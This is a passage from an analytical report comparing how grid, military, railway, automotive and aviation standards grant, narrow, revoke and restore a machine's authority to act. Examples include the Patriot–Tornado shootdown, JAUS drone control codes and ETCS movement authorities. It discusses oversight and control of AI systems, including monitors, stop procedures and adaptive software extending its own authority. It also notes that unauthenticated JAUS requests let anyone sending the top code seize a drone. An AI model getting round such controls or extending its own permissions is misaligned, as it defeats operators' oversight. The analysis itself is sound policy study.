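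FERC accepted the need for exceptions but objected to utilities granting themselves exceptions without reporting them. It ordered NERC to develop clear criteria, mandatory reporting and an annual summary of how utilities use the exceptions. A rule requiring every controller to check a revocation list before opening a breaker would also need exceptions from the start, because some devices could not perform the check. The rule would have to specify what those devices may do instead.

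### Milliseconds and minutes

In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) use the term *governance latency gap* for cases where safe operation requires action faster than the human judgment, authorisation or accountability processes that the rules assume. In their example, software may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer.

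The gap is real in principle, but the example is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. Yazdinejad and colleagues give no measurement showing that a cyberattack on a substation requires a response in milliseconds. In their detailed version of the scenario, the software isolates parts of the computer network, reroutes control traffic and blocks suspicious addresses. They acknowledge that, in current practice, it would typically need human authorisation to change relay logic or operate physical switches. They call the scenario stylised and describe fully agentic defence, in which software selects its own responses without real-time approval, as largely conceptual or early-stage.

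Grid engineers also solved one version of this problem long ago. A protective relay measures the current and voltage at a point on the network and opens a circuit breaker if the readings match conditions an engineer has set. This often takes less than a tenth of a second, and nobody approves it at the time. The engineer and the utility approved it when they chose the settings, perhaps years earlier. The relay's permission state is narrow enough to fit on a settings sheet that lists the measurements, the breaker and the delay.

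Relays also deal with the return of permission. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as a branch that touches a wire and falls away, so an automatic recloser opens the circuit, waits and closes it again. If the fault is still there after a small, configurable number of attempts, the recloser locks out and cannot try again until somebody intervenes. The drone lacked a restoration rule of this sort at 14:41. The recloser has an easier job, though, because it can close the circuit to check whether the fault has gone, and a drone cannot safely fire to check whether the captain has changed his mind.

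Authority fixed in advance can still be unsafe. In the blackout of August 2003, a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line in Ohio, which had no fault, because heavy load and low voltage had produced readings within the range at which the relay was set to trip. The US–Canada task force that investigated the blackout concluded that the cascade became uncontrollable at this point. But investigators could establish why the relay had acted by comparing the readings with its settings, which engineers could then change.

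Adaptive software makes this harder. Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish ordinary automation, which carries out an action that someone has already approved, from an agentic system, which weighs the context and picks from several permitted responses. The engineer approves the list of responses without knowing which one the software will pick. If the software also learns from the outcomes, its response to the same readings may change after the engineer has signed off. A utility could still allow this if learning changed only how the software chose among permitted actions. If learning could add actions to the list, the software would be extending its own authority.

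Their remedy is an *autonomy envelope*, a document that specifies what software may do without human approval. It lists allowed actions and prohibited targets, sets safe fallback modes, and puts a time limit on autonomous action "unless renewed by a human". That last item is a lease. Outside the envelope, the software must escalate to a person when any one of four conditions holds:

(t > T) or (confidence < τC) or (risk > τR) or (externality > τX)

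Here T is a time limit, and the three τ terms are thresholds for the software's confidence in its assessment, for the risk, and for the effects on outside parties. The paper gives no values for any of these, and operators and regulators would have to set them.

Escalation alone does not close the gap. If a decision is due in 50 milliseconds and the engineer takes five minutes to answer, the software spends those five minutes in what the paper calls a "reduced-authority safe mode", so what it may do in that mode matters more than the request for help. The formula restricts the software when confidence falls below τC but has no matching rule for when confidence rises above it again, so it does not prevent the flickering permissions that Oktenli warns about.

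The paper also argues that accountability becomes unclear because no operator approved the action when it happened. This is less convincing for a relay, since the utility answers for the settings it chose. The argument is stronger for adaptive software, because the person who signed the envelope may have been unable to foresee the action. Even then, the envelope would show who permitted it.

### Guidance from governments, and Article 14

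In December 2025, the US cyber agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep humans responsible for safety, oversee AI systems, and include failsafes so that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. This guidance suits the breaker controller better than a blanket refusal to act would, but it is only advice, and it sets no time limits and no test that a utility could fail.

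Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which will be binding, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

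The halt requirement is more useful to a tester than "appropriate levels of human judgment", because a controller that cannot be interrupted would plainly fail. However, the article does not specify who may restart the system or set a deadline for stopping, so a controller that took ten minutes to stop might pass. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the definition of safety components, so the defensive software in the substation scenario could fall outside this category. The Act does not apply to military systems like the patrol drone.

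Article 14 does not yet apply. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI in an amending law that entered into force in July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, which include the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already regulated under other EU safety laws.

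### The rules compared, stage by stage

The table compares the binding texts with ordinary relay practice. The two grid standards have strong rules on records, and *CIP-004-7* also has strong rules on revocation, but those cover only people. Only the recloser has an explicit rule for regaining permission.

| Stage | Operating orders (*TOP-001-6*) | Staff access (*CIP-004-7*) | Relays and reclosers | AI oversight (Article 14) |
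|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Transmission operators and balancing authorities may issue binding instructions | Based on need | An engineer approves the settings | No rule |
| Delegation | Organisations must give staff authority over planned outages of control equipment | No rule for passing access on | None; a relay has nobody to delegate to | No rule |
| Narrowing | No rule | Unneeded access goes by the end of the next day after a job change | Engineers change the settings | A person can override an output |
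| Revocation | No rule | 24 hours to 30 days, depending on the access | Staff take the device out of service | A stop procedure with no deadline |
| Lost contact | Backup links, and notice of long outages | No rule | The device keeps acting on local measurements | No rule |
| Restoration | No rule | A returning worker needs authorisation again | A few automatic attempts, then lockout until somebody intervenes | No rule |
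| Expiry | No rule | None, but periodic reviews | None; settings last until someone changes them | No rule |
| Record | Logs and voice recordings | Dated forms and logs, kept for three years | Event records in modern devices | A separate article requires logs |

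## How do military systems settle who controls a machine and what it may do?

Air defence poses the same problem as the protective relay, but with greater danger. Missiles arrive too fast for a crew to debate each one, so commanders decide beforehand what a weapon may fire at. CNAS (2021), a history from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces the practice back to a torpedo that entered combat in 1943 and homed in on the sound of German submarines. The kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 then pushed the US military towards automating its air defences.

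Engineers have published separate standards for which control station a drone or robot should obey, with messages defined precisely enough to test. But a drone that obeys the right station may still have no rule for whether it is allowed to shoot.

### Permission set before the target appears

The simplest kind of advance permission is weapons control status, a single word that a commander sends to air-defence crews.

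| Status | What the crew may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Any aircraft it has not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only aircraft it has identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order |

"Weapons free" and "weapons tight" differ only in whether crews may fire at unidentified aircraft. A commander can narrow the permission of every battery in a region by changing one word, provided the crews hear it. Other orders have to cover how to identify an aircraft and what to do if the radio fails.

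Ships' captains give more detailed permissions in their battle orders. *Battle Orders*, a set of US Navy training slides posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, prompts captains to decide how much latitude to give the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. The slides recommend using engagement criteria and pre-planned responses to get weapons ready. The captain is delegating to another person, who can ask what the captain meant.

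Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, automates some of these decisions. Its crew can enter *doctrine statements*, which are rules that trigger a response when a radar track meets criteria such as speed, altitude, range and identity. In an invented example, the system engages any unidentified track that is within 30 kilometres, below 100 metres and approaching at more than 800 kilometres an hour. The captain decides which statements are active, and the ship can then respond faster than a person could.

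A doctrine statement has much the same form as the order to the patrol drone, so software can clearly store the conditions for using force. Making the rule readable by another manufacturer's system is harder. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, requires a narrative description of how crews insert doctrine "to adjust and select automated system reactions". That would help a new crew understand its ship but would not let another company's drone load the same rule.

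### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

Late on 22 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry.

The battery had no assigned role against aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. Batteries were also allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. That permission applied to the Tornado because the battery's computer classified it as one of these missiles.

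The computer made this classification from the track's flight profile and other characteristics, including its failure to answer an identification signal. The Army had programmed very broad criteria that covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as it began its descent. The aircraft's encrypted identification equipment had a fault that the crew did not know about. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

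The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and, FlightGlobal reported, up to 50 tracks to monitor. They fired, and followed their rules of engagement. American investigators also concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report.

So the commanders' permission was broader in practice than on paper. They had allowed the battery to fire at a class of target, but the software's criteria determined what fell into that class. An engineer who widened the criteria would have widened the permission without any change to the commanders' orders. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

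Weapons hold might not have saved the Tornado either, because that status still permits self-defence, which was the rule the crew fired under.

The crew could also fire in self-defence on the same terms as a fully connected battery, even though they had less information. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was working largely on its own. The crew could not see the wider air picture, and their isolation may be why they never received the missing codes.

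A stricter rule might forbid a battery without a data link or a full set of codes to fire at any type of target that a friendly aircraft could be mistaken for. That would probably have saved the Tornado, but against an enemy with good anti-radiation missiles it might have got the battery's crew killed. The choice depends on what is likely to be in the sky. In Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, and therefore a poor match for that war.

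The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Oktenli asks for persistent evidence before a weapon regains permission to fire. The Tornado case suggests a similar test before the weapon first uses that permission, although a crew that really is under attack will not always have time to wait.

Before the official findings came out, the former Pentagon official Philip Coyle told the *Los Angeles Times* (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that investigators would look closely at Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system can engage a target without a person approving each launch. In the Tornado's case, though, the crew decided to launch, according to the British summary. They relied on a mistaken classification, after training that had taught Patriot crews to trust the system,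 so a rule requiring human approval for each shot would not have prevented the launch.

The Army nevertheless wanted less automation afterwards. One of its briefings recommended operating Patriot batteries manually and making "every effort" to avoid autonomous fire units, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator oversight and control.

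The British inquiry lists eight contributory factors, including the aircraft's route and the instructions given to aircrew, but does not rank them. Better permission rules might have prevented the shootdown, but so might a working transponder. A Patriot also shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's public summary adds little about that case, and its full report is classified.

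### Which station does the robot obey?

The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS) is a family of message standards for robots and the stations that control them. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes its core document, *AS5710A JAUS Core Service Set*, and reaffirmed it in 2015. One of the services the document defines, access control, determines which station's commands a robot accepts.

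OpenJAUS's *AccessControl*, part of a developers' guide that a software company publishes with SAE's permission, sets out the rules as a table of states and messages. Each station has an authority code from 0 to 255. The robot has a default code, which its builders set, and a current code, which it takes from the station in control. A station needs a code at least equal to the default to take control of a free robot, and one higher than the current code to take control from another station.

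Suppose the patrol drone uses JAUS, with a default code of 50 and a timeout of 10 seconds. The codes, the timeout and the colonel's intervention are invented.

| Time | What happens | How the drone responds |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The captain's station requests control with code 120 | Accepts and starts its timer |
| 14:05 | A lieutenant's station requests control with code 100 | Refuses, citing insufficient authority |
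| 14:06 | A second captain's station requests control with code 120 | Refuses, because an equal code is not enough |
| 14:10 | The colonel's station requests control with code 200 | Accepts, and notifies the captain's station that it has lost control |
| 14:15 | The colonel's station releases control | Confirms the release; no station is now in control |
| 14:16 | The captain's station requests control again | Accepts and restarts its timer |
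| 14:31 | The link drops | Releases control within 10 seconds |
| 14:41 | The link returns and the captain's station requests control | Accepts at once |

This counts as a specification, though it covers only a small part of the problem. Two systems built to it would refuse the same request at 14:06, and a tester could identify one that did not. The reply to a request is also a number. In OpenJAUS's *ConfirmControl* (2019), 0 means acceptance, 1 means "not available" and 2 means insufficient authority.

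A station has to keep repeating its request for control, or it loses control when the timeout runs out. JAUS lets the builder choose the length of the timeout. OpenJAUS's *ReportTimeout* (2019) shows it as one byte of whole seconds, so it cannot exceed 255 seconds. A value of zero turns the timeout off, so a robot with that setting would go on treating a silent station as its controller until a station with a higher code displaced it or the silent station came back and released control.

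Access control ends the captain's control at 14:31, but leaves other services, or whoever wrote the drone's mission software, to determine whether the drone should keep tracking the truck, fly home or fire. According to OpenJAUS's *Core_v1_1ServiceSet*, a controlled service executes only commands from its controlling station. But the captain's order to engage matching trucks has been on board since 14:00, so the drone needs no new command to act on it.

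OpenJAUS's *RequestControl* (2019) shows that a request for control contains only one field, the authority code. The request can't specify an action, a place, an end time or who granted the authority, and it includes no proof that the sender is entitled to the code it sends. A network can authenticate stations by other means, but if it doesn't, anyone who can reach the drone and send code 255 can take it over.

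JAUS lets a station take control of one service or a group of related services, so designers can set different requirements for different functions of a robot. A designer could put weapon release behind a separate service with a default code of 150. The captain could then steer the drone, but only the colonel's station could command a shot. This is a useful safeguard, but it still depends only on the requesting station's code. If navigation degraded at 14:33, the colonel's station would still have a code of 200 and could still command a shot.

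### Handing over instead of taking over

Pre-emption is poorly suited to shift changes, because an operator who relieves a colleague of equal rank has the same authority code and the robot will reject the request for control. The US Army's interoperability profile for ground robots therefore adds a handoff procedure to JAUS.

The relief operator's station sends the robot a handoff request, and the robot passes it to the station in control. The request includes an authority code and, as OpenJAUS's *RequestHandoff* (2019) shows, a text explanation. The controlling operator can agree, refuse or put off the decision. OpenJAUS's *ConfirmHandoffRequest* also lists outcomes for a queued request, a controller who has not answered in time, and a robot that cannot offer a handoff. The builder sets the time limit in seconds, and a value of zero disables it.

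This suits how people work better, because the outgoing operator can object. But the text explanation is for a human reader, and the robot cannot enforce an instruction in it such as "tracking only, do not engage". The procedure gives the new operator control of the same services as the old one, without narrowing that control.

Companies are still adopting JAUS. In October 2025, the drone maker AeroVironment announced that it would integrate the standard into its control software (press release in I-Connect007, *AV, OpenJAUS Announce Collaboration for Autonomous Uncrewed System (UxS) Interoperability*, 2025).

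### NATO's levels of control

NATO's *STANAG 4586* (2012) standardises the messages between drones and control stations so that allies can share drones. Each country used to buy its own aircraft with its own control station, and one country's station could not communicate with another's drone. A draft of the 2012 edition divides what a station can do into five levels of interoperability, which the table applies to the patrol drone.

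| Level | What the station can do | On the patrol drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly | Headquarters watches video that the captain's station forwards |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly | A nearby platoon picks up the video from the drone |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload | An allied operator points the camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | An allied operator flies the drone |
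| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery | An allied airfield lands it |

The levels are independent, so an ally can control the camera while the captain's station keeps control of the flight. This is a form of narrowing, because the captain can share one function and keep the rest.

NATO's levels of control do not separate weapons from sensors, because the standard counts both as payload. The standard has separate messages for commanding weapons, so a builder can treat them differently. But an allied operator could not tell from "level 3" alone whether she may fire.

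A station requests control of an aircraft by sending message 1, the CUCS Authorisation Request (the CUCS is the core part of the control station). The vehicle-specific module (VSM), which translates between NATO's standard messages and a particular aircraft, replies with message 2, the VSM Authorisation Response. Separate messages coordinate a change of data link and report the progress of a handover, which NATO defines as transferring an aircraft "from one controlling authority to another".

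The parts of the system can be in different places, so a builder could put the vehicle-specific module on the ground. If that module also controlled whose commands the drone accepts, a broken radio link would leave the drone unable to check them. Any rule that has to work without the link therefore needs to run on board.

Suppose operators at two allied stations want the same drone, one to watch a convoy and the other to search for a downed pilot. An override message can transmit a demand to take over, but somebody must have agreed beforehand which station may send it. NATO leaves that decision to each operation. The agreement does not define a concept of operations, the plan for who will use a system and how, and levels 3 to 5 assume that such a plan already allows another unit to operate the drone.

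The agreement also has a published way to test compliance, which most of the policies on autonomy lack. NATO's *Conformance Test Criteria for AEP-84* (2017) sets out how to show that a control system conforms at a given level, and provides for a list of systems that pass. NATO published a new edition in 2017, and a retailer's listing for one of its volumes, *AEP-84 Volume 2* (2017), shows that another document replaced that volume in 2021, so some technical details have probably changed.

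STANAG 4586 may cover more than who has control. The draft's list of messages includes a group for autonomy, with names such as Activity Constraint, Constraint Response and Area Definition. These names suggest that a station and an aircraft can exchange limits on an activity, perhaps including the area where it may take place. If so, a programme could use these messages to send the drone the captain's box on the map. The names alone are not enough to tell whether a constraint can depend on the state of the link, or what happens when it lapses. STANAG 4586 has no evident rule for changing permissions, but it may still be able to express conditions.

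### Newer American architectures

The US armed services have since developed broader architectures for uncrewed systems. The Air Force's Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) defines common messages for assigning tasks to aircraft and sensors and reporting their status. The Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) divides an uncrewed vessel's software into services, such as manoeuvring and mission management, with standard interfaces between them. The Air Force also has a reference architecture for collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It separates the mission software from the software that keeps the aircraft flying.

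In public, the services mostly present these architectures as a way to combine parts from different suppliers and replace one company's software without rebuilding the vehicle. They have said much less about what a vehicle is permitted to do. Little of the combat-aircraft architecture in particular is public, so its restricted documents could contain rules about permission.

Tasking is similar to permission but not the same. UMAA, for example, defines a lifecycle for commands, with states such as executing, completed, failed and cancelled. If a vessel is told to follow a boat and the boat enters a neighbouring country's waters, the task is still executing, whether or not the vessel is allowed to follow. A planner can write a boundary into the task, but then every planner has to remember to do it, and the limit ends when the task does.

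The split between mission software and flight software could still be useful, because every command from the mission software has to cross the boundary between them. That boundary is a natural place for an enforcement point outside the AI. A check there could block a forbidden manoeuvre or weapon release, whichever company had supplied the mission software. The check would need a permission state to compare commands against, in a format that all the suppliers could read.

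### Control and permission can come apart

Military engineers have separately solved two parts of the problem in the drone example. An Aegis-style rule could express most of the captain's conditions for engaging the truck, and JAUS could settle whether the captain's station or the colonel's has control. The condition that an operator must be on the link needs both, because the firing rule has to check whether anyone has control, and who.

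A capable builder could connect a weapon's rules to the JAUS control state so that the system checks that state before every shot, and some programmes may already do this. Problems arise when two builders make the connection differently.

When the colonel's station takes control at 14:10, the captain's rule about trucks is still in the drone's memory. One builder might cancel every standing permission whenever control changes, because the new controller should grant her own. Another might keep the captain's rule in force so that the drone remains useful when shifts change. A third might keep permission to track but suspend permission to engage. All three drones would reply identically to every JAUS request in the table, so a colonel who had trained on the first could take over the second without realising that it was still allowed to fire.

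## How do railways, automated cars and other civil safety standards transfer control?

A train that crosses a European border may carry one manufacturer's equipment and receive commands from another's, and both must interpret the train's permissions the same way. The European Train Control System (ETCS), the European Union's common signalling system, therefore specifies how a train gets permission to move, how that permission is reduced and how the control centre withdraws it. ETCS comes closer to specifying a full authority lifecycle than any of the military standards.

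### A train's permission to move

The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) publishes the ETCS specifications. The main one, SUBSET-026, defines the system's operating modes, the transitions between them and the data that trackside equipment and trains exchange, as *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) explains.

On lines with continuous radio, a control centre computer called a radio block centre sends each train a *movement authority*. ERA's *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) defines the end of this authority as the "location to which the train is permitted to proceed". A computer on the train stores the authority and continually calculates the train's stopping distance. If the driver does not brake in time, the computer does. According to *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (2026), this computer can apply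 the brakes but not the power, which is controlled by the driver or separate automatic driving software.

Authority to move along a track is also easy to compare. Authority to move up to 8 kilometres is narrower than authority to move up to 10, and builders will agree on that, though they might disagree about what "follow this truck" allows.

The control centre can attach a timer to each section of track that an authority covers. ERA explains that when the timer runs out, the section is no longer available to the train and the authority shrinks. The timer makes the authority a lease on that section, so the control centre can give the section to another train without having to contact the first one. The timer stops once the train has passed a set point, because a train that is already in a section cannot release it.

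Normally the control centre extends the authority before the train has to slow down. To shorten it, the centre proposes a nearer stopping point. The on-board computer accepts only if the train can still stop there with normal braking; otherwise the old authority remains in force. The centre needs this acceptance because it must not give the track beyond the new stopping point to anyone else until it knows that the first train will stop before reaching it.

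SUBSET-026 defines two kinds of emergency stop, neither of which needs the train's agreement. An unconditional emergency stop makes the train brake at once, wherever it is. A conditional one names a location, and the train ignores it if it has already passed that point. *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* concludes that a movement authority can be extended but not revoked, "only cooperatively shortened", but that is true only of ordinary messages.

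### One train, from grant to standstill

This example takes its speed and braking rates from *GeoShield* (2025), which studied attacks on control systems and simulated a train under ETCS. The train runs at 90 metres a second, or 324 kilometres an hour. Its normal brakes slow it by 0.6 metres per second every second, and its emergency brakes by 1.2. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, so the train needs 6.75 kilometres to stop with normal brakes and about 3.4 with emergency brakes. A real on-board computer would add margins for slopes, brake delays and errors in measuring position. The other figures, including a 20-second limit on radio silence, are invented.

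| Time | Distance travelled | What happens | Authority ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 km | The control centre grants a movement authority | 10 km |
| 30 s | 2.7 km | The control centre extends it | 25 km |
| 40 s | 3.6 km | The control centre asks the train to stop at 8 km; the train has 4.4 km left and needs 6.75, so it refuses | 25 km |
| 50 s | 4.5 km | The control centre asks the train to stop at 20 km, and the train accepts | 20 km |
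| 60 s | 5.4 km | The last radio message arrives | 20 km |
| 80 s | 7.2 km | The 20 seconds run out and the normal brakes come on | 20 km |

The train stops two and a half minutes later, at 13.95 kilometres, about six kilometres short of its limit. Without the extension at 30 seconds, it would have had to start braking at 3.25 kilometres, 36 seconds into the journey. If the request at 40 seconds had been about a danger at 8 kilometres, the control centre could have sent an emergency stop instead, which would have halted the train just before 7 kilometres.

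The limit on radio silence is called T_NVCONTACT, which ERA defines as the maximum time without a safe message from the radio block centre before the train reacts. Each railway sets its own value and chooses whether the train then applies its emergency brakes, applies its normal brakes, or does nothing. Suppose a landslide blocks the track at 12 kilometres just after the last message arrives.

| Chosen reaction | Where the train would stop on a clear track | What happens at the landslide |
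|---|---|---|
| Emergency brakes | 10.6 km | The train stops 1.4 km short |
| Normal brakes | 13.95 km | The train hits it at about 174 km/h |
| None | 20 km | The train hits it at 324 km/h |

In all three cases, the train obeys a movement authority that has gone out of date, and nobody can reach the train to change it.

By default, SUBSET-026 sets no time limit on radio silence and requires no reaction to it. Radio gaps are common, and the control centre has already reserved up to 20 kilometres of track. Stopping every train after a short silence would strand passengers to guard against landslides, which are very rare. The specification also lets a railway mark places such as tunnels as *radio holes*, where trains do not count silence.

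Like *TOP-001-6*, ETCS specifies the procedure and lets whoever runs the line set the number. The EU's register of railway infrastructure has an entry for the number, so a train operator can look it up before sending a train. A colonel borrowing another unit's drone would benefit from a similar register.

### Getting permission back

The railway's choice of brakes determines what happens when the radio returns. If the emergency brakes were used, the train must come to a standstill, the driver must acknowledge what happened, and the train must then receive new permission before it can move again. If the control centre had ordered an unconditional emergency stop, it must also cancel that order, because the train will not accept a new movement authority until it does.

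The operating rules for people in ERA (2022) cover the same moment, including how to authorise a driver to pass the end of an authority and what to do with a train after an emergency stop of this kind. A driver can also get permission to continue on her own responsibility, at no more than 40 kilometres an hour unless the country has set a different limit. The first permission to move again is limited, and a person has to agree to it.

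The normal-brake option is less strict. If a valid message arrives before the train has stopped, the brakes can release and the train can continue under its old authority. This resembles the flickering permission that worries Oktenli, but it does little harm on a railway because the control centre has reserved that stretch of track for the train throughout. The drone has no such protection at 14:41, because nobody has kept the valley unchanged for it.

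Testers can check all this. SUBSET-026 has a table of every permitted change of mode and its conditions. Directive 3000.09's state transition matrix could be a similar table if programmes had to include permission in it. Separate documents specify the tests. ERA's *SUBSET-041* (2023), which covers performance, ties its requirements to events at the interfaces between different suppliers' equipment, where testers can generally measure them. The movement-authority rules are also exact enough for researchers to model. *Final Report on Validation and Verification*, by Cavalli, Santos and colleagues, describes checks of that chapter for openETCS, a project that built a formal model of the system.

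None of this protects a train from a bad order. In *GeoShield*'s simulated attack, the control centre sends an incorrect movement authority to a train with an obstacle 10 kilometres ahead. Unlike a JAUS request, an ETCS radio message carries a cryptographic code that shows who sent it, but the code cannot show that the order is correct. The Patriot crew had a similar problem when their computer misidentified a Tornado as a missile.

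Railways are still working out how a person should quickly withdraw a train's permission to move. *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by Signaller action* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, covers a signaller who hears of a danger from track workers, a driver or a weather service and has to stop a train before it gets there. It excludes trains moving without a movement authority (MA). In *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026), the partnership wants signallers to be able to draw an area in real time and slow every train in it with a single action. How far each train's permission shrinks should depend on the actual risk. These design decisions are not final, but the captain would need a similar capability if he had thirty drones in the valley.

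### When a car asks its driver to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars that keep their lane and control their speed on motorways while the driver does something else. United Nations (2020) treaty records list 57 parties to it. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour. The version in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The values below come from that version. Some may have changed since, because a Council of the EU paper lists the regulation among many that governments could amend in June 2026.

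When the system can no longer cope, it issues a *transition demand*, a warning to the driver to take over. UNECE explains that any film playing on the car's own screens must stop at that moment. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, which normally means turning on the hazard lights and braking to a stop at no more than 4 m/s². The manoeuvre may not start until ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe fault, in which case it can start at once.

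If the end of the motorway is known in advance, the system must issue its takeover demand early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver is asleep. At the full speed of 130 kilometres an hour, that means at least 524 metres before the end, because the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared.

During those ten seconds the car goes on steering and braking, with nearly all the authority it had before. Oktenli wants a weapon to lose authority at once and regain it slowly. But a car that lost authority at once would crash, so it has to keep it until a driver takes over or the car has stopped. Both rules restore authority slowly. After a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the driver cannot switch the system back on until the car has been turned off and started again.

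The driver can also take over without waiting for a demand, either by braking harder than the system or by turning the wheel with enough force to exceed a threshold that prevents accidental override. However, the car may reduce or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. This gives the car a narrow power to overrule the driver. I would be uneasy about a weapon with the same power, though in a car it helps to avoid a crash if the sensors are right.

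The car must also check that its driver is available, by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. If it cannot, it warns her, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues a transition demand. The captain's condition that an operator be on the radio link is weaker, because the link can be working when nobody is at the operator's station.

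### Cars with nobody to ask

A driverless taxi has no driver to take control. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to the vehicle-rules tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Negotiators were still amending its fallback requirements in the final version.

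A parallel text for countries outside the UN's type-approval system requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and document a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle can do the whole job of driving safely. The manufacturer must also monitor vehicles after their release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This approach covers far more situations than Regulation 157 and resembles the Pentagon's senior review, but adds monitoring afterwards. However, a safety case leaves more to the manufacturer than a ten-second rule does, so two approved taxis could respond differently to the same blocked road.

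Stopping is not always the safe choice either. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about six metres because it had not detected that she was underneath. Pulling over would be sensible after most collisions, but a fallback that runs without human approval still depends on what the machine detects around it.

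### A general framework for handing over control

ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, is meant to describe control transfer for all kinds of AI systems. It treats a system as moving between states that an outside controller can observe, and a transfer as one controller taking over and another giving up control.

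The document also covers the overhead of a transfer and how to react to uncertainty during one. In the valley, the captain's operator may need 15 seconds to understand the video before she can decide anything, and those seconds are part of the overhead of giving her control. Uncertainty arises if her station requests control and the link drops before the reply arrives. The drone may have granted her control while she believes she does not have it. JAUS limits how long this mismatch can last, because the drone releases control when her requests stop.

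TS 8200 gives a buyer good questions to ask, including who can see the system's state and what resources a handover takes. But ISO describes it as "a basic framework with principles, characteristics and approaches", and despite its name it is closer to a reference architecture than to a specification in the sense used here. It covers everything from office software to vehicles, so it cannot set a ten-second rule or a message format.

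### The monitor and the trusted backup

Aircraft engineers have a narrower standard for software they cannot fully check in advance. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, sets out an architecture for *run-time assurance*. Engineers normally show that aircraft software is safe before it flies, but run-time assurance lets them fly a *complex function*, such as an autopilot based on machine learning, if something simpler monitors it.

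A safety monitor observes the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. According to ASTM International, if the monitor determines that the function is working incorrectly or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, it disengages the function and starts a recovery function. A switch connects whichever function is in charge to the aircraft's controls. Engineers have to be able to trust the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, but they don't have to trust the complex function. A published aviation standard therefore includes the enforcement point outside the AI that Oktenli asks for.

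ASTM International's contents list for the standard includes a worked example of a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Suppose an aircraft is heading for a hillside and needs four seconds to pull up. A monitor that waits until three seconds before impact acts too late. The monitor has to keep calculating whether the recovery would still work, and switch just before it wouldn't. If it switches much earlier, it will keep interrupting safe low-level flying, and pilots will want to turn it off.

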